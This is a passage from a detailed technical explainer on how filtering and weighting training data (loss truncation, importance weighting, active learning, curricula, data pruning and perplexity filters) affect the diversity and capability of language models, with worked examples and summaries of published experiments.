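Here p is the model's current probability for the token, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.09. For stories, the best γ was far smaller, 0.00001, with a minimum weight of 0.2, so nearly all tokens counted in full. The MAUVE score rose to 64.6. Open-ended writing seems to benefit from very mild down-weighting of unlikely tokens, though Ji and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival.

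A more drastic form of weighting has since become popular for fine-tuning. It replaces the loss −log p with −p, which has the same effect as multiplying each token's log loss by its probability. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a paper on training models with long worked solutions, calls this loss "recently popularized". On the three-answer question, the average loss is −(0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c), where a, b and c are the probabilities the model gives to the answers. This is lowest when a is 1, so a model that fully minimizes it gives only the most common answer, even though no filter has removed any examples.

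Removing confusing examples may be fine when a task has one right answer and the model is already good at it. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) ranked training tokens by the probability a model gave them before fine-tuning. With a strong model, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens beat ordinary training on all of them, and the improbable tokens acted mainly as noise. These scores don't measure whether the model can still produce less common answers.

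### Precision and recall

Precision and recall can separate the gain from the loss. For a model that generates text, precision is the share of its outputs that are plausible under the real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the model can produce. In the three-answer example, the model trained on A and B has a precision of 100%, because everything it produces occurs in the data, and a recall of 90%. When trained on A alone, it still has a precision of 100%, but its recall is 70%. Recall includes errors in the data, so the fall in recall from removing C is an improvement if C was wrong.

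*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) proves that loss truncation is equivalent to maximizing precision at a fixed recall. Dropping a quarter of the data trains the model for the best precision available at a recall of 75%, and the loss doesn't penalize the model for missing the rest.

Their experiment supports this only in part. They fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on WritingPrompts, and estimated both measures by comparing 2,000 generated stories with real ones:

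| Training method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| Truncation, dropping the least likely quarter | 85.5% | 8.9% |
| Reversed truncation, dropping the most likely stories | 85.5% | 9.3% |
| Weighting each token by the square root of its probability | 99.3% | 0.2% |

Truncation raised precision, as the theory predicts, but recall didn't fall. It may have had little room to, since the theorem describes a model that fits its kept data almost perfectly, and a model with a recall of 8.9% is nowhere near that. Oddly, dropping the most likely stories gave the same precision as dropping the least likely ones, which makes it doubtful that the choice of stories caused the gain. The trade-off is much clearer with square-root weighting, where almost everything the model wrote was plausible but it covered almost none of the real stories.

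Raising the temperature setting makes a model's choice of words more random, but it doesn't reliably restore the lost variety. Verine and colleagues show that it often lowers recall as well. At most points in a text, only a few of the thousands of tokens make sense, so extra randomness mostly adds nonsense. In the three-answer example, a higher temperature would make C more likely, but it would do the same for every wrong answer the model had learned to avoid.

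### Can weighting undo the bias?

In principle, a developer can correct for selection by giving extra weight to examples that were unlikely to survive it. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give the exact weights:

weight = overall keep rate / chance of keeping this example

Suppose 1,000 answers split into 700 A, 200 B and 100 C, and a filter keeps all of A and B but a random quarter of C. This leaves 700, 200 and 25 examples, an overall keep rate of 0.925. Each kept example is then weighted by the overall keep rate divided by the keep rate for its answer, which is 0.925 for A and B and 0.925 / 0.25, or 3.7, for C. The weighted totals are 647.5, 185 and 92.5, which match the original shares of 70%, 20% and 10%.

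With this correction, 25 examples now stand for 100, so any peculiarity in them counts four times as much. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that such weights reduce bias but make the trained model vary more from sample to sample. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the errors can become very large when selection is strong.

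Weighting examples by the inverse of their probability of being kept also requires every example to have had some chance of being kept. In much statistical work these probabilities have to be estimated. With an uncertainty filter the developer knows them exactly, but a fixed threshold makes each one either 1 or 0. The kept examples therefore all get the same weight, so the correction changes nothing, and the dropped examples are no longer in the data to be weighted.

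*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) works out the size of this remaining error. In active learning, a model selects which examples people should label, usually the ones it is least sure about. This makes the average loss on the selected examples a biased estimate of the average loss on the full set. Farquhar and colleagues found that, of 15 highly cited papers that used active learning on images, two mentioned this bias and none corrected it.

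Their preferred estimator, called LURE, multiplies the loss of the m-th example chosen by

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

N is the number of examples available, M is the number to be chosen, and q is the probability of choosing this example at this step. For the first of 10 picks from a pool of 100, an example with a q of 0.01, the same as under random choice, gets a weight of 1. An example five times as likely to be chosen gets a weight of 0.27, and one a fifth as likely gets 4.64. The extra terms correct for the bias that simple inverse weights would have because each pick removes an example from the pool.

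If the selection rule never picks certain examples, the weighted estimate is too low on average by exactly the sum of their losses divided by the total number of examples. Suppose 90 of 100 examples have a loss of 0.5 and the other 10 have a loss of 4.6. The true average is 0.91, but if the rule never selects those 10, the weighted estimate averages 0.45. Filters that drop the highest-loss examples cause the largest error, because no other 10 examples have as much total loss. Farquhar and colleagues show that the ideal rule for estimating the average picks examples with probability proportional to their loss, so it picks high-loss examples most often.

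Correcting the estimate doesn't always produce a better model. In linear regression, where every point affects the whole fitted line, training with the weights lowered the error on new data. In small neural networks that classified images, the weights removed the bias but left test results the same or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting, which makes a model's loss on its training examples look too low. Choosing hard examples makes the loss look too high, so the two errors partly cancel, and removing one leaves the other uncorrected. By the same reasoning, a filter that drops hard examples should add to the error from overfitting, since both make the loss look too low. This is a conjecture, because their experiments covered only selection that favours unusual or informative examples.

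One suggested fix for examples with zero probability of being kept is to choose at random some of the time. A perplexity filter could keep a random 5% of the documents it would otherwise drop and give each one 20 times the normal weight. On average this restores the original proportions, including the proportion of junk, because a page of garbled text that gets through also counts 20 times. Since the weights depend only on the chance of being kept, they are the same for examples the developer wanted to remove and examples the filter would have dropped by mistake.

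## Should hard examples be dropped, sought out or postponed?

A filter that drops high-perplexity text discards the examples its reference model finds hardest. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning treat hard examples quite differently. Active learning seeks them out, curriculum learning postpones them, and data pruning usually keeps them and drops the easy ones. The advice differs partly because each approach tries to save something different:

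| Approach | What it tries to save | What happens to a hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Human labelling | A person labels it early |
| Curriculum learning | Training time | The model sees it later |
| Data pruning | Training on redundant examples | It usually stays |
| Perplexity filtering | Training on junk | It usually goes |

Active learning also usually starts with less information than pruning. It begins with a large unlabelled pool, while pruning normally begins with a labelled dataset (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025, *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*). Active learning is therefore limited to scores that don't need labels, like entropy, while pruning can also use the loss.

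### Active learning: label what the model is unsure about

Labelling at random wastes effort when the interesting class is rare. If one news story in 1,000 is about a given topic, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none at all. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, proposed uncertainty sampling instead:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
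2. Apply it to every unlabelled text, and pick the few whose probability of belonging to the class is closest to 0.5.
3. Have a person label them.
4. Retrain on everything labelled so far, and repeat.

They tested this on about 319,000 news headlines and ten topics, each covering less than 0.5% of the headlines. Every run began with three headlines on the topic and added four at a time, up to 999. For stories about Burma, the resulting classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.65. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to match uncertainty sampling's score.

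The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of choosing examples by uncertainty. On six of the ten topics, training on 999 chosen headlines gave better results than training on the full set, which scored only 0.46 on Burma. Lewis and Gale suspected that the full set did worse because their classifier picked too many word features when it had a lot of data. They also found that an unrepresentative starting set could greatly delay the discovery of further examples, since a classifier may be confidently wrong about a kind of text it has never seen.

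Uncertainty sampling assumes that a label will help the model with whatever confuses it. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found that this often isn't true in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. They tried eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, and none of the methods consistently beat random choice.

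To find out why, they mapped each dataset with the confidence and variability measures of dataset cartography. Between 25% and 30% of the examples had low confidence and low variability, which means the models never learned them. Wrong labels were too few to explain this. In a sample of 100 such examples from each of two datasets, every one belonged to a recognizable group. Some questions required reading words in the picture or knowing what a car's badge stands for. Others required several steps of reasoning or were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Active learning used its early picks on these questions because the models stayed unsure about them, while random selection chose them only in proportion to their number.

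When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly unlearnable questions, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. But the unlearnable group made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the removed questions came from outside it. The removal explains active learning's failure but isn't a practical fix, because it used labels for the whole pool, which active learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

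### Curriculum learning: easy first, hard later

In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed training networks on easier examples first. Such a curriculum needs a difficulty score and a pacing function, which sets how much of the ranked data is available at each step. Self-paced learning, which Pawan Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2010, takes the difficulty score from the model being trained. At each stage the model learns only from examples whose loss is below a threshold, and the threshold rises until every example is included. Loss truncation uses nearly the same rule, but its threshold never rises to include every example.

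Relaxing the filter later in training makes a large difference, because the model still trains on the postponed examples. If half the data joins after the fifth of ten epochs, the model trains on those examples five times instead of ten. They count for less overall, but the model finishes training on the original proportions. On the earlier question with three answers, it might learn a split of 78/22/0 in the first stage and then move back towards 70/20/10, which it couldn't do if the examples had been dropped.

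In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image models to find out when the order of training examples matters. They combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. With the random order, the training set still grew over time, but examples were added regardless of difficulty.

With full-length training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no ordering of the examples was significantly better than ordinary training. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average. To account for this, Wu and colleagues repeated ordinary training 540 times, grouped the runs in threes, and found that the best schedules had no advantage over the best groups.

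Easy-first order helped when training was very short, about one to five epochs, and it helped most in the shortest runs. It also outperformed the alternatives by a wide margin when the researchers shuffled between 20 and 80% of the labels. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise left out the noisy images until training ended. The gain there came from dropping bad data, so the noisy-label result is weak evidence for postponement.

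Recent work on language models is more favourable to ordering the training data, though it rarely uses an uncertainty score. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered a small training set by each text's estimated influence on training, which beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points with RoBERTa models and 4.6 with Llama models.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the effect of ordering text from that of leaving some out. It took three easy-to-hard pretraining curricula, based on vocabulary diversity, length and compressibility, in which performance peaked early and fell near the end. It then retrained on only the text from before the peak, which left out the hardest text. In shuffled order, this subset beat random training on the full data, and in easy-to-hard order it did better still. However, the experiment used only curricula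 whose performance had fallen as the hardest text arrived, which favours leaving that text out.

A curriculum can also change the odds of seeing an example without excluding it. In a fine-tuning experiment, *LLM Complexity* (2026) drew examples with probability proportional to

exp(−difficulty / τ)

where difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and τ is a setting that changes during training. At a τ of 0.5, the model sees a hardest example 14% as often as an easiest one; at a τ of 5, 82% as often. Every example always has some chance of appearing. The paper's own difficulty score gave higher average accuracy than length or running time did in the same scheme, so the choice of score matters as well as the schedule.

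### Data pruning: keep what the model struggles with

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network forgets each training image. A forgetting event happens when the network classifies an image correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. An image classified right, wrong, right, wrong has two forgetting events. An image that the network never learns counts as forgotten infinitely many times.

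In CIFAR-10, 31% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. These were typically obvious pictures, such as a plane against a clear sky. Removing the 30% of the dataset with the fewest events barely changed test accuracy, whereas removing images at random quickly lowered it. The easy images were mostly redundant, because a network that had learned the harder ones could classify them anyway.

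The forgetting count doesn't separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones, though. When Toneva and colleagues randomized 20% of the labels, the mislabelled images were forgotten most often. They also removed blocks of 5,000 images from the unaltered dataset, one block at a time. The resulting model was worse when the removed images had been forgotten more often, except at the very top of the ranking, where some images seemed to do harm.

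Forgetting counts need a long training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work earlier. Their GraNd score is the size of the gradient that an example produces, averaged over several networks with different random starts:

GraNd = average of ‖gradient of the example's loss‖

The GraNd score is used because, in a single training step, removing an example can change the progress on any other example by at most a constant times the size of the removed example's gradient. A low score therefore guarantees a small influence at that step, but a high score doesn't guarantee a large one, since large gradients can cancel one another out.

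EL2N, the length of the error vector, approximates GraNd with less computation, and it worked better. Paul and colleagues averaged it over ten networks early in training and kept the highest-scoring images. They could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of about 1% at most. An earlier version of the paper reported that GraNd worked even on untrained networks. In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected it, but the rest of their findings held up.

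### Why the best choice can switch

Forgetting counts and EL2N both favour hard examples, but Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that this advice is wrong for small datasets. Their theory uses the perceptron, a very simple classifier that divides inputs with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels random inputs, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's rule:

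label y = sign(T · x)

margin = J · (y × x)

Here x is an input of N random numbers, and J holds the N weights of a roughly trained probe model. An input with a large margin is easy because it lies far from the boundary on the correct side, and one with a small margin is hard. The method keeps a fraction f of the examples, chosen by margin, and trains a new student on them, also with N weights. The result depends on f, on the accuracy of the probe and on α, the number of examples before pruning divided by N.

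When α is small, it is better to keep the easy examples. In the paper's simulations N = 200, so a typical input is about 14 units long. An easy input might extend 2 units in the direction of T and a hard one only 0.1, so almost everything in the hard input is irrelevant to the rule. A student trained on a few hundred hard examples overfits to the irrelevant parts, while easy examples at least point it in roughly the right direction.

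When α is large, the student's direction is already roughly right. It classifies inputs far from the boundary correctly, so training on more of them changes little. Correcting the small remaining error in the boundary's position requires inputs close to it. Sorscher and colleagues describe the easy examples as providing coarse information and the hard ones as providing fine information.

They calculate that with random data, the error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving it takes twice as many. With ideal pruning, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each halving takes at most a roughly fixed number of extra examples. But this requires keeping a smaller fraction of the original dataset as it grows. If that fraction is fixed, the error eventually returns to the slower rate of decline seen with random data.

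Selecting hard examples also requires a nearly perfect measure of difficulty. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. An example that is hard for the probe may lie far from the true boundary, in which case it gives little information about exactly where that boundary is.

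The switch from easy to hard also appeared when they trained a real network on CIFAR-10 images chosen by EL2N score. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Only a few of the scores they compared let them discard about 20% of the images without lowering accuracy, and pruning with any of the scores worsened the imbalance between classes.

The theory doesn't cover label noise, because the teacher's labels are always correct. Its hard examples are all correctly labelled points close to the boundary, so the advice to keep hard examples in a large dataset doesn't directly apply to web text.

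### When random choice wins

When only a small share of the data is kept, even a sensible difficulty score may not beat random selection. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, cite tests in which random pruning beat most other methods when 30% or less of the data was kept, and they prove why pruning by score can fail there. With random pruning, the average loss on the kept data approaches the average loss on all the data as the dataset grows, so both have the same best-fitting model. With score-based pruning, the kept data approach a different distribution, which may have a different best-fitting model. If it does, adding more data won't close the performance gap.

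This result is compatible with Sorscher and colleagues' apparently conflicting finding that heavy pruning of large datasets gave the largest gains, because their perceptron student can match its teacher exactly. The teacher's rule fits every possible subset without error, so selection never changes the best fit. When labels vary or no available model fits every example, the best fit depends on which examples remain.

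To correct the shift, Ayed and Hayou suggest choosing 90% of the kept examples by score and 10% at random. This helped on toy problems and looked promising on images, but they don't claim it reliably beats random pruning.

Selection also takes time. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 methods on four image datasets, counting both selection and training time. At each of 16 time budgets, every method could use its best tested combination of keep rate and training length. A random method or ordinary training on all the data did best at every budget. The best score-based or similarly elaborate method that fit the budget trailed by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

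EL2N did especially badly with small subsets. With 5% of CIFAR-10, it reached 15% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 56% for the worst of 30 random subsets. Liu and Han computed the scores after one epoch, earlier than Paul and colleagues had recommended, but even with scores from epoch 20, accuracy at low keep rates was at least 26 points below that of random selection. Paul and colleagues had seen a similar collapse and suspected that choosing the hardest images leaves whole parts of the dataset uncovered. At keep rates of 50% and above, choosing the images forgotten most often frequently gave the best accuracy, though most methods had similar results.

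Most of the selection time goes to training a scoring model and running it over the full dataset, so keeping fewer examples doesn't reduce it. When 5% of ImageNet was kept, selection took 62 to 77% of the total time. Reusing one subset spreads the selection time over many training runs, but a random subset of the same size shortens training just as much and takes almost no time to select.

These figures need adjusting for language models. Scoring a text takes only a forward pass, roughly a third of the computation of a training step for a model of the same size. A reference model with 125 million parameters can therefore score a text with about 1/72 of the computation needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on it. If half the texts are kept, scoring adds about 3% to the training computation, not counting the computation needed to train the small model. The accuracy problem remains even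 when selection takes little computation.

### Noise, data and capacity

The best argument for dropping hard examples is that they can be noisy. Paul and colleagues ranked the images in CIFAR-10 by EL2N score and trained on different windows of the ranking, each holding 40% of the images. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset. When they randomized 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the highest-scoring images.

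A filter that drops a fixed number of high-loss examples removes more atypical ones when fewer labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 500 atypical examples, and a filter drops the 500 examples with the highest loss. If 400 of those have wrong labels and the rest are atypical, the filter removes a fifth of the atypical examples. If only 50 have wrong labels, it removes nine-tenths of them. Paul and colleagues recommend tuning the window on a validation set, a labelled sample kept out of training. That works for average accuracy, but if the validation set has hardly any atypical examples, accuracy on it will show little sign that the filter has removed them from the training data.

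When labels are clean, whether to favour hard examples depends on how much data there is, and pretraining changes how much is enough. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, already pretrained on a large collection, on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, and it did as well as or better than when fine-tuned on the whole set. Pretraining doesn't always make a small set of hard examples enough, though. The pretrained language models in the WinoGrande experiments couldn't learn from a small set of ambiguous questions alone.

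A model's size affects whether hard examples are worth postponing or seeking out. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia language models of several sizes on data in random order and in three linguistic curricula. In the smaller models, the curricula made late training more stable than random order did, but the difference was smaller in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source of text appeared in training, so the effect may not be due to difficulty alone.

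A modest change in model size may not alter which examples are useful. Toneva and colleagues used forgetting counts from one network to remove 30% of CIFAR-10 for a larger one, and the larger network still performed nearly as well as with all the data. But a new ability can change which examples are useful. The models that Karamcheti and colleagues tested couldn't learn to answer questions about words in a photograph, but a model that can read would be able to. A small reference model may likewise give high perplexity to text from which only a larger model could learn. This could happen even if the two models' perplexity rankings agreed closely, since both could rank the same text highest.

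## Does perplexity filtering make language models more capable?

In two early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, perplexity filtering improved language models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The two research groups measured improvement differently and disagreed about how large the reference model has to be. In later work, whether filtering helps depends much more on how much text and computing power a developer has.

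### The early experiments

Marion and colleagues took 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl, after rule-based filters had removed repetitive pages, pages full of special characters and toxic text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on different perplexity bands, each for the same number of steps, and measured each model's perplexity on held-out text from the same snapshot.

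The best result came from ranking the training data by perplexity under a 52-billion-parameter reference model and keeping the middle half. This lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, while keeping only the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping the lowest-perplexity data was never the best choice.

A large reference model seemed essential. The best model trained on data filtered with the 52-billion-parameter reference had a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one using a 124-million-parameter reference, and filtering with the small reference did worse than not filtering. With larger final models of 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from perplexity filtering reached 1.5%. But models of that size trained on random subsets also did well, sometimes better than those trained on the full dataset, so the choice of text may explain only part of the gain.

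Ankner and colleagues instead tested their models on 33 question-answering tasks and corrected each score for guessing:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 40% on four-choice questions has a normalized accuracy of 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. They used two datasets. The Pile combines 22 sources, including code, legal text and scientific papers, and only 16% of it is general web text. Dolma is 81% Common Crawl. Each filter used their small reference model and kept half the text. Average scores for final models with 1 billion parameters were:

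| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Dropping the more surprising half of the data, as many pretraining filters do in milder form, lowered the average score on both datasets. Keeping the middle band worked best on Dolma but was slightly worse than no filter on the Pile.

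Ankner and colleagues chose the best perplexity bands using the same tasks on which they reported results, which inflates the 1-billion-parameter scores. The same choices also improved 3-billion-parameter models, raising the average score from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma. Every model had enough text to train without repeating any, so the unfiltered model also served as a matched random baseline.

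### What the average hides

The five groups of tasks did not all improve. These are the scores for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Task group | Pile, all | Pile, highest half | Dolma, all | Dolma, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 21.82 | 25.80 | 23.56 | 24.19 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 13.09 | 16.24 | 14.29 | 16.48 |
| Language understanding | 39.08 | 43.32 | 39.57 | 41.80 |
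| Symbolic problem solving | 4.88 | 2.91 | 4.40 | 3.30 |
| Reading comprehension | 14.28 | 15.07 | 14.20 | 13.19 |

Performance on symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic, logic and algorithms, fell by 40% on the Pile and 25% on Dolma. A change in the mix of sources may explain the fall. Filtering the Pile nearly doubled the share of two web collections and cut the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and PubMed Central papers by at least two thirds. Since this filter kept the most surprising text, it must have dropped the code and papers because they were easy to predict. A perplexity filter can therefore remove predictable text by mistake, as well as unusual text.

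The evidence for harm to symbolic skills is only suggestive. Models of this size barely beat guessing on these tasks, each result is an average of only two runs, and the 1-billion-parameter models' scores fell much less (from 3.53 to 3.36 on the Pile). Ankner and colleagues left the effect on tasks from heavily pruned domains to future work.

Other filters also improve some skills and weaken others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web pages that resembled questions from ten common benchmarks. The resulting model had the highest average score on those ten (66.5) but came third on 39 others, scoring 44.2 against the best model's 46.4.

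### Why test perplexity and benchmarks disagree

Ankner and colleagues' filters worsened test perplexity. On the Pile, the filter that raised the 1-billion-parameter model's benchmark average also raised its test perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51. On Dolma, test perplexity rose from 13.53 to 14.33.

Filtering can raise a model's test perplexity while improving its benchmark scores, partly because the test text comes from the original data, including the kinds of text that the filter removed. Suppose the test set is 80% web pages and 20% code, and filtering lowers the model's loss on web pages from 2.5 to 2.4 but raises its loss on code from 1.0 to 1.6. The average loss rises from 2.20 to 2.24, even though the model now predicts most of the text better, and its score on a benchmark about everyday knowledge may well improve. Neither measure is enough by itself, because test perplexity penalizes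 a model for predicting junk badly and a benchmark average misses the loss of any skill that its questions don't cover.

A second cause is that perplexity depends on how much probability the right answer gets, while accuracy depends only on whether that answer is ranked first. Take ten questions with two options each. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right with a perplexity of 1.82. Another gives it 0.95 on nine questions and 0.2 on the tenth, so it gets only nine right but has a lower perplexity of 1.23. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because differences in confidence also affect it. It also proves that if a transformer of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence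 that the model gets wrong with very low perplexity.

The choice of measure also affects whether small reference models appear to help. Marion and colleagues found no benefit from using one when they measured test perplexity, while Ankner and colleagues found a clear benefit on benchmarks.

### Replacing the model with word counts

The prior-based filter, which Seo and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tests whether the scorer needs to be a language model at all. It starts from each token's prior, which is its overall frequency:

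prior of a token = its count in the corpus / count of all tokens

For each document, the filter computes the average of the log priors and the standard deviation of the priors, ignoring word order. Ordinary prose mixes common words like "the" and "is" with rarer words that carry the meaning, in fairly steady proportions. A page of odd symbols has an unusually low average. A bare list of nouns may have a normal average but an unusual spread, because it lacks the common words. The filter drops the documents farthest from the median on either measure.

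Seo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a small version of Dolma, keeping half of the text each time. The perplexity filter kept the middle of the ranking, and the scores cover 20 benchmarks:

| Measure | No filter | Perplexity | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
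| Symbolic problem solving | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

If simple counts work at least as well as perplexity, much of the benefit of perplexity filtering on web text may come from spotting pages with a strange mix of words, and a model's uncertainty in context would add little. When perplexity and average log prior each marked 10% of the documents as outliers, nearly half of the perplexity outliers were also outliers by average log prior, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Filtering by uncertainty in context may even do harm, since the two scores disagree most about symbolic tasks.

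The averages are fragile, though, because commonsense reasoning accounts for 2.29 of the 2.44 points that the perplexity filter gained over no filter, and the unfiltered model's score of 0.44 on that group is suspiciously low. On the other four groups combined, perplexity filtering made almost no difference, while filtering by word frequency still helped.

Perplexity filtering may have hurt symbolic skills because code was a small part of the web dataset and looked unusual beside everything else. When Seo and colleagues trained a model of the same size on a dataset consisting mainly of code, perplexity filtering raised its symbolic score from 9.51 to 11.21. Filtering by word frequency has a milder form of the same problem, and counting the frequencies on an equal mix of Dolma and GitHub raised the symbolic score from 11.13 to 12.22.

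### Filtering text that is already clean

Perplexity filtering may help less once other methods have cleaned the data. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ClimbMix, an English corpus of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already curated. Each method chose 2.6% of the documents. The perplexity filter took them from the middle of the perplexity ranking, as Ankner and colleagues advise for filtered data.

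Random choice gave a lower loss than the perplexity filter on held-out ClimbMix text at all five model sizes, and its advantage grew from 1.3% at 125 million parameters to 3.0% at 1.3 billion. This test favours random choice, as described above, because the text comes from the unfiltered corpus. But random choice also scored higher on the average of 22 benchmark tasks at four of the five sizes. Those differences were small. The largest models scored 0.261 with random choice and 0.254 with the perplexity filter. The filter also kept far less of the data than the 50% that had worked for Ankner and colleagues, so the result doesn't rule out that a gentler filter would help.

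Meng and colleagues tested a system in which language-model agents write selection programs and improve them by trial and error. One of its two best programs chose a third of the documents at random, and the other chose half. Both used perplexity as only one of several signals for choosing the rest. One of them gave less weight to low perplexity when a page's wording was repetitive, since boilerplate is also easy to predict. The other raised the benchmark average of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.273.

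Perplexity seems to be a weak predictor of which code examples are useful. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimated how much each training sample helped a model on programming tasks. On one benchmark, samples with low and high perplexity looked more useful than those in between, while on another, usefulness rose steadily with perplexity. The differences were tiny in every case.

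### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked how good a model could get from a given pool of text if computing cost didn't matter. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a raw version of Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters:

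| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier recognizes as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many duplicate lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

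Each model's loss was measured on three datasets cleaner than the raw pool: English web text, educational web pages and synthetic text. Models trained on the raw pool therefore had no advantage from being tested on similar data.

With little computation, models trained on the unfiltered pool did worst. At 15 million parameters, there was no sign that training on unfiltered text would ever overtake the four milder filters. But from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better than those trained with any of the five filters, given enough training. Results on ordinary benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend. A filter that keeps 2.1% of a 670-million-token pool leaves only 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results with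 a large enough model and enough training.

Raw text needed more passes to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool was larger. To beat the best result that RefinedWeb reached after any amount of training, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three through a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten through one of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model trained on raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

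Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the data. The first was random strings of words drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. These strings hurt small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order. Models with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original pool. A shuffled page about France still puts "Paris" and "France" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

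The benefit disappeared at the very start of a document. The first token gives no clue to whether a page is normal or shuffled, so a model trained on both kinds has to spread its probability over both. Later in the document, a large model can tell the two apart and predict normal text as usual.

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for raw text to outperform filtered text across their whole 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection. They extrapolated in two ways, one with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter and one with a fixed number of passes over the data. Both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs and ten times one forecast for 2030. The estimate could easily be far off, because it extends a trend from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large.

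### Does this apply to uncertainty filters?

The five filters use fixed rules and classifiers, and none of them uses a model's uncertainty. Mohri and colleagues' theory, however, covers any filter. They treat a large trained model as a weighted vote among the training examples most similar to a question. If the question has one right answer, filtering lowers the loss by

gain = −log[P + (1 − P) × r]

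where P is the right answer's share of the vote before filtering, and r is the keep rate for wrong answers divided by the keep rate for right ones. Filtering helps only if r is below 1.

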